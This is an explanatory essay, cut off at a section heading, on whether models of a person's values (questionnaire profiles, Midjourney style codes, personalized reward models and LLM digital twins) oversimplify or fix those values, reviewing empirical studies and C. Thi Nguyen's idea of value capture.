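# Whether models of a person's values oversimplify and fix them, and how this affects self-understanding

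## What is a model of a person's values, and what is the worry about it?

A value model is an external record, profile or trained system that states or predicts what a person values or likes. Examples include a set of questionnaire scores, a written list of principles, and a chatbot that someone has trained to answer as they would. Psychologists have collected questionnaire scores for decades. Language models have now made much more elaborate value models possible, and people disagree about whether these help a person understand what they care about or leave them with a simplified, out-of-date copy of it.

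An everyday example is the personalisation feature that the image generator Midjourney added in June 2024. At launch, a user picked the better of two pictures about 200 times, and the software turned the choices into a short code that pulled later images towards that user's taste (Dataconomy, 2024). The essayist Gwern Branwen, posting on Reddit as gwern, tried it for a week and made 5,445 choices. Branwen could see that the code made a difference, and it moved the images some way from the colourful, single-figure "Midjourney look". But Branwen noticed little gain after the first 400 choices or so, and complained that most of the comparisons were uninformative. For example, if someone prefers a de Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the choice doesn't show whether they disliked the swimsuit, the colours or photography in general. Another user in the thread had ranked about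 2,000 images, most of them unlike anything that user would want to make, and found that the code still caught "some of my key tastes", including a feeling for narrative detail that the user could not explain.

### Values, tastes and preferences

A value is something a person holds important in living and choosing, such as honesty or independence. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies most of the measuring instruments below, defines basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". "Trans-situational" means that someone who values honesty values it at work and at home, not only in the conversation where it came up. A taste is a pattern of liking and judging in matters such as art, food or style, and people often can't give reasons for their tastes. A preference is narrower than either, since it only ranks one option over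 another. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) also distinguishes all three from belief, which concerns what a person takes to be true.

Preferences are evidence of values and tastes, though not always good evidence. Someone who values independence may still take a salaried job over freelance work because the rent is due, and a system given only that choice would infer that they love security. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. Many value models still start from choices because choices are easy to collect. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that people can say which of two poems is better long before they could write the better one.

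### From a written statement to a style code

The simplest model of a person's values is a written statement, which may be a few lines or many pages long. The person can read and edit it, and can have help writing it. *Taste Is Not a Moat*, a blog post about working with AI, recommends an "A/B interview", in which a language model presents pairs of options and the person picks one from each pair and tries to say why. After ten to fifteen rounds, the model writes up the answers as a document to consult in later sessions.

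A value profile replaces the prose with scores on a fixed list of values. The best-known list, Schwartz's, had ten values in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided them into nineteen and arranged these in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

| Place on the circle | Values, with the goal of each |
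|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought (one's own ideas); self-direction in action (one's own decisions); stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards); dominance (control over people); resources (control over material and social means) |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | face (keeping up one's public image) |
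| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming others) |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | humility (one's smallness in the larger scheme) |
| Self-transcendence | dependability (being reliable to one's group); caring (devotion to its welfare); concern (equality and justice for all); nature (protecting the environment); tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself) |

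The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature" (quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*), and the respondent rates how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me". The researcher averages the three ratings for each value and then usually subtracts the respondent's average across all nineteen values. If a man's tradition items average 5.0 and his ratings overall average 4.2, his score for tradition is +0.8. Someone who gives the tradition items the same ratings but averages 5.0 on every value scores zero for tradition. The profile therefore shows how important each value is to a person relative to their other values, not how strongly they hold it.

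*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that uses a person's nineteen value scores to tailor advice. When a user asks for advice, the system rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value, and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. For example, if a user scores +0.8 on tradition but it is only half relevant, the product is 0.4, which ranks below a fully relevant value with a score of +0.5.

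Schwartz never took the number of values to be a fact of nature. In 1992 he called his own division of the circle "arbitrary", because he thinks the motivations shade into one another, as colours do. The nineteen values also can't all be measured equally well. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people and found that a revised questionnaire measured fifteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most.

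A style code, like the one in the Midjourney case, has no list behind it that a user could inspect. Branwen's was e8gre27, and the only way to see what taste it represents is to generate pictures with it. Midjourney has since reduced the work of setting up a profile. According to its *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile now needs 40 ratings to start, should be fairly stable by 200, and still improves at 2,000. One person can also keep several profiles, which makes some allowance for tastes that may differ from project to project.

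### How choices become scores

A reward model is a trained function that gives an option a score standing for how much someone would prefer it. Write r(A) for the score of option A. Developers usually fit such functions to pairwise choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which gives the probability that a person picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

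Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a woman picks A over B about 73 times in 100, A's score is one point higher than B's, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. If she also picks B over C 73 times in 100, C is one point below B and two below A. The formula then predicts that she will pick A over C about 88 times in 100, although she has never compared the two. Training does the same thing on a large scale. The computer adjusts the function until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and then uses it to score options that the person has never seen.

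The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the scores cannot show whether the woman loves A or merely dislikes it less than the rest. The formula also places all the options on a single scale, so it cannot represent somebody who usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, perhaps because colour decides one pair and subject another. If those three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three options the same score, which makes a person with definite tastes look indifferent.

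Branwen's complaint about wasted comparisons can also be put mathematically. A choice that the system can already predict with 95% confidence provides less than 0.29 bits of information, while a choice it rates as even provides one bit. Branwen guessed that 50 well-chosen pairs might work better than the 1,500 or more that Midjourney had offered.

Most reward models in use combine the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company collects choices from many paid raters, fits one reward model to all the choices, and trains a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A reward model represents one person's preferences only when that person supplies the choices.

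### Digital twins, and why anyone wants one

A digital twin is an AI system trained or prompted to answer and choose as one particular person would. Researchers also call these systems "mimetic models". A twin can contain any of the simpler forms, such as a written profile that it consults, but unlike them it produces new sentences and decisions in that person's name.

The fullest plan for such a model is *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025), which Branwen kept revising until June 2026. One motive is to protect people from deception. Branwen's great-aunt had stopped trusting herself to recognise telephone scams and let her daughter screen all her calls, and Branwen expects most people to need a similar go-between once AI-written deception is good enough. The other motive concerns work. Branwen finds that ordinary chatbots write in a voice no particular person has, because their training averages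 over raters who disagree, and that time spent correcting them is wasted, because the corrections do not change the underlying model.

A guardian angel would instead train on everything its owner has written, and keep training as new text arrives, so that corrections last. Branwen suggests running several copies at once and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, which would prompt the system to stop and ask the owner a question. Branwen thinks the choice of question matters more than the volume of data, because daily life is predictable and seldom tests people's deeper preferences, whereas a strange hypothetical may test them. Branwen also suspects that the main differences between people in personality and moral values would fit into a few kilobits, if one knew what to ask. How accurate such twins can be is an empirical question. The plan requires that the twin amplify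 its owner rather than replace them, that it not steer them towards ends that are not their own, and that it help them develop, since a twin of somebody's average, unexamined preferences would, in Branwen's words, "settle for mediocrity and stasis". In the summer of 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype with about a gigabyte of personal text, including more than a million chat messages.

Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes modelling a person for a different reason. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that neighbours could settle a dispute over noise or smoke by private payment if bargaining were easy enough. It seldom is, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier imagines that everyone has a "personal advocate", an AI agent that makes thousands of small deals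 using a model of its owner's preferences. The owner might accept loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or share a car if that adds less than ten minutes to the journey. A parent whose child has asthma could have the agent charge diesel lorries more to enter the street. Krier says that the agent's model of its owner would never be perfect and that it should follow the owner's "own evolution". He also says that designing an agent that is loyal to its user, and showing that it is loyal, is "the hardest part".

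Others have taken up the idea. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that continuously align to people's preferences. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which personal agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for the attendees of a village.

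### Five claims against value models

Critics tend to treat several complaints as one. At least five are distinct, since any one of them could be true while the others were false.

The most familiar worry is that turning values into a model flattens them, losing detail, context or conflict. In Lambert's technical version, a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, along with the rater's culture and how the question was worded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem would justify using a single number, but it assumes, among other things, that preferences are consistent. Lambert thinks essentially none of its assumptions hold for the model's training data. *On Faking It*, an essay on taste, gives a more humanistic version, in which a model captures only the "residue" of taste, the list or the recommendation, and misses the contingent,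 social process that produced it.

Even a detailed model of a person's values could do harm by fixing them, which means holding the person to the values recorded at one time, so that later change is slowed or missed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build on profiles because they take values to be stable, whereas Lambert says that preferences drift even while raters are still labelling. Midjourney's moodboards, which are collections of images that serve as a style, are a literal example of fixing. When a user changes a board, the system issues a new code, but according to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, the old code still produces the old style, even after the user deletes the board.

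A model of a person's values may also lead that person to misread themselves. A woman who sees "low on tradition" in her profile may start to explain her own conduct by it and stop noticing when it does not fit. A related but stronger worry is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", in which an external and usually simplified statement of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning without being adapted.

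Even if the profile never misleads its owner, it may mislead other people. An employer or new acquaintance who sees the profile before meeting the owner may treat them as a type. In Krier's example, the lorry's agent deals with a price for using the street and need never learn about the child with asthma. This is arguably either a loss of understanding or a welcome form of privacy.

Critics' last claim is that models of values will make people more alike. Putting values on a common scale, which sociologists call commensuration, lets people compare them, rank them and select the ones that score well, and critics expect values to converge as a result. Branwen, who does not oppose value models, reported having to make an effort not to vote for the glossy, redundant image every time, and blamed the sameness of AI pictures more on the raters than on the software. *Taste Test*, a critic's essay,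 goes further, arguing that taste becomes fashion when it resolves into a system, and that fashion makes people alike. Perfectly accurate models would not answer this complaint, since the pressure to converge comes from comparing and selecting values.

### Three replies

Defenders claim that a model can give people self-knowledge by revealing values they had missed. The Midjourney user whose code reflected a liking for narrative detail is a small example. Yun and colleagues had twenty people chat with an AI companion for a month, then showed them what the system had inferred about their values. Participants praised the "third-person mirror" but objected when the system gave too much weight to a passing remark or relied on archetypes.

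The second benefit defenders claim is that a model can preserve a person's values when the person has forgotten them or can no longer speak. Defenders and critics are often looking at the same fact here. When a moodboard code outlasts its board, for example, critics can describe it as a fixed record and defenders as a saved one.

A model can also be shared. In the system that Midjourney's *Personalization* describes, anyone who knows another user's code can add it to a prompt and see their own idea in that person's style. Describing that person's taste in words would rarely make this possible.

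These replies only partly answer the complaints. The reply about self-knowledge addresses whether owners misread themselves, and the one about sharing addresses whether others misread them, but neither denies that models lose detail. On flattening and diversity, defenders more often compare personal models with the alternative. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that Midjourney used to fill the gaps in everybody's prompts with the combined preferences of its whole community. Someone who declines a personal model may get that average instead, and even a crude model of one person could be closer to that person than a refined model of the community.

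## How much of a person's taste or values can a model hold?

Even a crude model of one person seems to predict that person's choices better than a refined model of their community does. The best evidence comes from reward models that are mostly the same for everyone, with only a short list of numbers specific to each person. This design is simple enough that we can also work out what it must leave out.

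### A person as a list of weights

A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as the length of an answer or the pace of a film. Write f(x) for the list of option x's feature scores, and w_u for person u's weights, one for each feature. The person's score for the option is then a weighted sum:

r_u(x) = w_u · f(x)

The dot means multiplying each feature score by its weight and adding the products. Suppose the options are chatbot answers and the only features are detail and warmth. One answer scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. For a user who weights detail at 3 and warmth at 1, the totals are 2.9 and 1.7. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a 77% chance that the user picks the detailed answer. For a user with the opposite weights, the chance is 23%.

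Developers don't have to name the features in advance. They collect choices from many people, record who made each one, and fit the features and everyone's weights together, much as they would fit an ordinary reward model. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only that person's weights, which takes far fewer choices. Such models are called "low-rank" because they use a small number of features to represent a much larger table of scores. A table of 1,000 people's scores for 10,000 options has ten million entries, but a model with 20 features can rebuild it from 220,000 numbers, 20 for each person and 20 for each option.

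In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind on top of an existing reward model, which turns each chatbot answer into 4,096 numbers. Their features are weighted sums of those numbers. They tried between 2 and 50 features and used performance on held-back data to choose how many to keep. Each person's weights could not be negative and had to add up to one, so a person's score for an answer is in effect a weighted average of features shared by everyone.

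Their largest test with real people used PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and participants from 75 countries. They learned the features from 643 people, then fitted weights for 643 new people using an average of fewer than four examples from each. The model picked the person's preferred answer 71% of the time and was as accurate for the new people as for the original group. A single model shared by everyone reached 62.5%. The gain was smaller among forty workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, at three to six percentage points depending on the amount of training data.

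Bose and colleagues also invented 2,000 users by mixing ten existing reward models in various proportions. For the most varied of these, the method predicted 94% of choices. The invented users are weighted sums by construction, so the method only had to find the right weights. With real people, it got about three choices in ten wrong. Some of these errors must be noise, since people don't always repeat their own choices, and some must come from having so few examples. The experiment can't show how many, if any, come from things about people that no weighted sum would capture.

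Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a simple reason for modelling individuals. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a shared model can disappoint the 49% every time, or alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. To control how much users disagreed, they used invented users. They computed 13 properties of a text, such as length and number of adverbs, and defined each user by whether they liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users. The model had to learn its own features without seeing these properties. When users disagreed strongly, it needed at least 32 features to perform well, even though the users' preferences depended on only 13 properties, so the number of features in a model is a poor guide to how many things a person cares about. After ten choices from a new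 user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices.

When they fitted personal weights to features learned from pooled choices, ignoring who had chosen what, the result was no better than the shared model. Pooling had apparently removed the differences that the weights were meant to capture. They also proved a bound on the prediction error. For a fixed number of raters, this bound never falls to zero, however many choices each rater makes, and only adding raters brings it down. The model may therefore have no feature for a taste that none of the raters share.

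A model that adds up weighted feature scores gives two options the same total if their feature scores match, however carefully the weights are fitted. Suppose two answers differ only in irony and no feature measures irony. The model then predicts that every user has a 50% chance of preferring either answer, even a user who can't stand irony. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a paper about teaching robots, describes choosing a finite feature set as truncating the set of all reward functions a person might have.

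### Mara's film evenings

Mara often chooses between a slow film, A, and a warm film, B. Alone, she picks A nine times in ten. With her daughter, she picks B nine times in ten. If a model is fitted to equal numbers of choices from both settings, with no record of which is which, A makes up half the choices, so the best fit gives the films equal scores and predicts 50%. This is the same result it would give for a viewer who really was indifferent, though Mara has a strong preference in each setting. More data of the same mixture would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

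Adding the setting as a feature repairs the model only if the setting is combined with a property of the film. A feature that just records whether the daughter is there adds the same amount to both films' scores, so the gap stays at zero. Let s be +1 when Mara is alone and −1 when she is with her daughter, and let the new feature be slowness multiplied by s, where slowness is 1 for A and 0 for B. A weight of 2.2 on this feature gives a gap of +2.2 when she is alone and −2.2 when she isn't. A gap of 2.2 corresponds to choosing the higher-scoring film about nine times in ten, so the model now predicts that she chooses A 90% of the time when alone and 10% of the time with her daughter.

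Adding the setting works only if someone knows it matters and has a record of it. If the choices are dated, the slow films might cluster on nights when the daughter is away, and an analyst could guess why. Midjourney's separate profiles solve the problem by having the user say which one applies. A digital twin built on a language model would probably do better than either, because it can draw on Mara's diary and doesn't depend on a fixed list of features, though the diary would have to mention the daughter.

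Critics who say that models flatten people tend to treat four kinds of loss as one, though each needs a different remedy. A model can leave out context, turn an unresolved conflict into a settled ranking, miss a judgement that the person can't put into words, or drift towards what people in general would say.

### Conflict, and judgement without words

Mara's taste in films is quite definite once we know who she is watching with. But suppose she is deciding whether to keep a job she loves or move to be near her ailing mother, and she can't rank the two. Philosophers test whether such options are tied by slightly improving one of them. If the job and the move were exactly equal for her, an extra £500 a year in salary should tip her towards the job. If she is still as torn as before, the options are not equal for her, and may not be comparable at all.

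A model that puts everything on one scale can't represent Mara's inability to rank the job and the move. If it gives them the same score, and scores the job higher with an extra £500, it must also score the better-paid job above the move. The model would predict only a very slight preference, so a record of choices would hardly reveal the mistake. The mistake would matter more if someone consulted the model about Mara, or if a digital twin had to decide for her, because either could act on a ranking she doesn't have. Often the conflict isn't even recorded, because a form offers two options and no way to answer "I can't rank these".

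Weights also obscure conflict between values. A woman who gives honesty and kindness a weight of one half each may tell the whole truth one day, keep quiet the next, and regret it both times. The same weights would describe someone who has calmly settled on a compromise, trading a little of one for a little of the other.

Models that learn from choices have an advantage with judgements that people can't explain. Barreto and colleagues point out that raters only have to rank answers, and the model's features can capture criteria the raters could never have stated. *mj personalization*, a set of notes on Midjourney's new feature, makes a similar point about style, saying that the system places a user's style in relation to other tastes instead of listing its traits. This is presumably how one user's code came to reflect a feeling for narrative detail. The user still couldn't see that by reading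 the code, so a model can hold a tacit judgement without making it easier to state.

How much of a person's taste a model can hold depends largely on which choices the system asks for. Gwern Branwen found Midjourney's image pairs uninformative and proposed pairs as similar as possible except in their aesthetics, so that each choice would point to one difference. Branwen also ignored the prompts while rating, because the pictures so often failed to follow them. The votes therefore contained nothing about whether a picture suited its purpose, which is a large part of many people's taste. In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, Branwen judged the personalization feature "inefficient, noisy, and crude" but still recommended it. Most of these faults come from how the company gathered the choices, and better pairs could fix them.

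Some judgements may not break up into features at all. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which proposes asking people about features directly, mentions someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preference about bounciness, colour or size. A model could give that person a weight for "is a football". But a model that had only the properties of balls might wrongly infer that the person likes balls that bounce less, and recommend a beanbag.

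The training objective can cause a model to drift towards average taste. A system trained to produce images that people prefer in more than half of comparisons can succeed by being reliably pleasant. Branwen wanted a model whose best image out of a hundred would beat every competing image. These two aims require different training, and people who care deeply about an art are often more interested in the best image than in the typical one.

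### Could a few kilobits be enough?

Branwen thinks that models could hold most of what distinguishes one person from another, and argues this most fully in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay about whether one could reconstruct a person from surviving records. People share most of their mental machinery, so an individual can be described as a small departure from a common template. The ways people differ are also correlated. An IQ score predicts a good deal about someone's education, and more when combined with two personality scores. Researchers have inferred personality from Facebook likes and shopping records, and have found that much of the information in a person's tweets is also in the tweets of accounts they interact with. Branwen concludes that a kilobyte could hold many such measurements and predict many things about the person.

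The low-rank models are at least compatible with the claim of "perhaps kilobits" in Gwern's plan for guardian angels. Fifty weights at eight bits each come to 400 bits, and each of Barreto's invented users takes only 13. However, those bits are meaningless without the features, which contain what the system has learned from everybody else. Gwern allows for this by assuming "an adequate encoding", so the claim is about how much a system must add for one more person when it already has a good model of people in general. Gwern also concedes that IQ and the main personality traits alone are "certainly nowhere near enough" to preserve someone's identity.

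Branwen's more contentious claim is about what the measurements fail to predict. Branwen argues that if someone's answers change from day to day, and neither anything stable in the person nor their surroundings explains the changes, they can hardly be a meaningful part of who that person is. That seems right, but such changes are hard to tell apart from Mara's. If a model leaves out the setting, her choices look random, and an analyst who treated them as noise would discard one of the most regular things about her.

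A model can also predict most of a person's choices and still miss the important ones. Suppose Mara would never sell her father's violin. The question may come up only once in her life, so getting it wrong would barely lower the model's average accuracy, though her family might regard her refusal to sell as the first thing to know about her.

To test the low-dimensional view, researchers could ask the same people new questions twice, some weeks apart and in the same setting, to measure how consistent each person is. They could then fit models with 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 numbers per person and see where accuracy on those questions stops rising. If accuracy levelled off after a few hundred numbers, close to people's own consistency, Branwen would be largely right. If it levelled off well below their consistency, the models would have missed some stable preferences, which would count against the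 low-dimensional view. So would accuracy that kept rising steadily into the thousands of numbers. The test would need to include rare and important choices and collect plenty of data from each person. Bose and colleagues settled on at most 50 features, but with four examples per person, more features could hardly have helped, however complicated the people were.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used data from 14,000 respondents to a European survey, across 28 countries, to measure how well a short profile of each person predicted their answers to 15 attitude questions. The profiles, which included country and personal values, accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. Values contributed about a third of that, or some 6% of the total. Even if half of all the variation were random error, the profiles would explain only about 38% of the rest.

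Suchecki and Florès also calculated how many effective dimensions the answers spanned. The number would be 15 if all the answers varied independently and equally, and 1 if they all moved together. For the human respondents it was 9.7. Random error inflates this figure somewhat, because errors on different questions are unrelated, but people's attitudes still don't reduce to two or three underlying traits. This is evidence against treating a short value profile as a full description of a person. It is much weaker evidence against Branwen's view, since a kilobyte can hold a thousand eight-bit numbers.

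### How well do digital twins predict their owners?

Digital twins allow a broader test because they can take in much more about a person than a profile does. The best-known early attempt is the 2024 simulation of 1,052 Americans by Park and colleagues. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes it, an AI interviewed each participant for two hours, and the researchers created a twin by putting the transcript, about 6,500 words, into a language model's prompt. They then compared the twin's survey answers with the participant's. People change some of their answers within two weeks, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's consistency over that period. If a man repeats 80% of his answers and his twin matches 68% of them, the twin scores 85%. The average score was also about 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

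*Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and published them for other researchers to use. Its digital twins, which are models of individual participants, reached 87% of the same kind of benchmark. Neither this figure nor the earlier one shows how well a twin would have done with no information about the person it models, so the figures don't establish that the twins are good portraits of individuals.

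*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The team, mostly at Columbia University, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers, and it answered the same new questions as the person. The researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The researchers also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers across the sample, which shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins that did too.

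| Information about the owner | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers came from the language model alone. Fourteen demographic facts, such as age, religion and party, provided most of the rest. The 500 answers added a statistically insignificant 0.002 to accuracy. They helped to tell people apart, but with a correlation of 0.197, the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between the people they modelled.

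A twin can rank people correctly and still be wrong about each of them, so its answers can correlate with theirs without being accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins with the full record might predict 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but does show who feels less in control. On that question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, so personal data sometimes matters a good deal. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each participant. Some statements are more widely agreed with than others, so a model that answered like a typical American would do well by that measure.

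The twins' answers also drifted towards the average, varying less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full twin had hundreds of its owner's answers to go on, but its responses were still closer to those of a twin built only on demographics (a typical difference of 13% of the scale) than to its owner's (25%). Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so the drift may affect some owners more than others.

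Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the original survey data. None beat plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 of the behavioural studies and added one about how party supporters think the other side sees them, which they chose to favour the twins because party membership bears directly on the answers. The twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals departed from them. Newer models and richer personal information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants a study would need.

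To look more closely at how the drift arises, Suchecki and Florès gave two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, each respondent's attributes and asked for that person's answers. On a common scale, the attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the humans'. The attribute closest in meaning to the question had the most influence on the models' answers, which varied along only about five dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the humans'. Asking the models again didn't recover the missing individual variation, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large. The models answered as if a woman who values tradition would always give the traditional answer, but real people with her profile often don't.

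The two models' answers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they stood for, while an ordinary statistical prediction from the same attributes had a correlation of 0.44. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical method, which was trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions. Still, it shows that the attributes contained more information about individuals than the language models extracted. Both models are small and far from the strongest available by November 2026, so a better model might close part of the gap.

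The twin studies offer mixed support for the idea that kilobits are enough to describe a person. Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results. The summary would hold about 13 kilobits, using Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character of English. But the full record gave a correlation of only 0.2, so the summary had little accuracy to lose. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, summarising Park's interviews barely reduced accuracy, but a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full text.

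These results don't settle what a guardian angel could do, because nearly all the twins above are general-purpose chatbots with a person's record in the prompt, a design that Branwen's plan rejects. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a benchmark, Psych-201, that supports Branwen's complaint about how companies train chatbots. Across several families of models, the training that follows the initial learning from text made the models behave less like people. The benchmark doesn't show that Branwen's remedy works, and the extra training that Peng and colleagues tried brought no gain. Branwen would score a twin on one person over a long period, by how often the owner endorses what it does and how heavily they edit its drafts. This score could reflect things that surveys don't cover, but it could also rise because the owner had stopped checking.

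### Predicting a choice and knowing the reason

All these studies measure how often a model gives the right answer, which it can do without representing the person's reasons. Suppose Mara picks warm films for her daughter, who sleeps badly after gloomy ones. The repaired model predicts Mara's choices nine times in ten but contains nothing about sleep. When her daughter is fifteen and sleeps well whatever she watches, Mara may go back to slow films. A friend who knew her reason would have expected the change, but the model will keep predicting warm films until enough new choices have accumulated.

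*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to superficial preferences when either could explain them. The researchers invented users whose values always coincided with a superficial preference. For example, one user might consistently choose AI systems that avoid harm and use formal language over systems that promote justice and use informal language. After showing a model 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swapped the pairings and asked it whether the user would prefer harm avoidance with informal language or justice with formal language. A model that had inferred the value rather than the style would pick harm avoidance.

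The values came from Schwartz's list and from the moral duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and the scenarios covered eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Crowdworkers checked that ordinary people regard the style preferences as shallower than the values. The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose but stayed below chance.

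The benchmark measures which explanation models guess when the recorded choices fit both equally well. Its users are invented, so they have no real motive for a model to get wrong, and the guess would suit a user who truly cared most about formality. The guess still matters because real records often fit more than one explanation. In the researchers' example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that concluded she prefers family doctors would steer her away from a specialist who explains things just as patiently. More visits of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake, but asking her whether she would rather see a hurried family doctor or a patient specialist probably would.

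## When does a simplified version of a value replace the original?

An inaccurate model of a person's values does them little harm until they start using it to make decisions. A patient who keeps choosing family doctors because they explain things well might read in her profile that she prefers family doctors, accept it, and stop considering specialists. C. Thi Nguyen's account of value capture offers an explanation for how a simplified version of a value can replace the original in this way. But Nguyen built the account around step counters and rankings, which are the same for everyone, so it may not apply to a model of one person.

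### The Fitbit holiday

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who took a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and they wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's step goal. Nguyen guesses that the couple never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their step count was clear and always in view, and they had no similar measure for evenings with friends.

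He defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or only half formed, or is still developing them.
2. The person's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit statement of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That statement, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in the part of life it concerns.

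Taking a value from someone else isn't capture if the person adapts it. A friend taught Nguyen what was thrilling in jazz, and he gradually worked out that slightly different things moved him. Capture also requires the measure to dominate, so Nguyen excludes cases of reflective control, in which someone uses a simplified measure but checks it against their fuller values and is ready to drop it. For example, a man who feels stiff and clumsy after years at a laptop might aim at a daily step count for a few months and then ask whether his body feels any better. He carries on if it does, adds other goals if it helps only a little, and takes the Fitbit off if it doesn't help.

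The definition applies whether or not the person consents. Someone who buys a Fitbit hoping that its numbers will replace their original values, and finds that they do, can meet all three conditions.

Value capture may replace a value that a person already holds, as when someone starts exercising for their health and ends up caring about their body mass index. It may also be a shortcut for someone who hasn't yet worked out what they value, such as a student who adopts her grade average as the point of her education. Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they don't. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding while she judges each of her articles by its citations and uses citations to decide what to write next, so asking her what she values would not reveal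 the change.

### How capture differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his work, Nguyen gives an example from New York policing that he says he learned from the television drama *The Wire*. When the city began counting arrests and closed cases, the numbers at first exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes and to write speeding tickets, which open and close a case at the same time. An officer who did this to keep his job, knowing that the streets were no safer, would be an example of Goodhart's law but not of value capture.

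Capture can also happen when the measure is accurate. John and Shelley's Fitbits may have counted every step correctly, and the walking may have made them fitter, but they gave up other things they cared about. An undated draft reply to Nguyen, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, distinguishes capture from Goodhart's law by motive: under Goodhart's law a simplified objective rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas in capture people internalise the simplification. A better measure may fix the first problem without fixing the second, so making value models more accurate would not be enough to prevent capture.

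### Why it might be harmful even when people choose it

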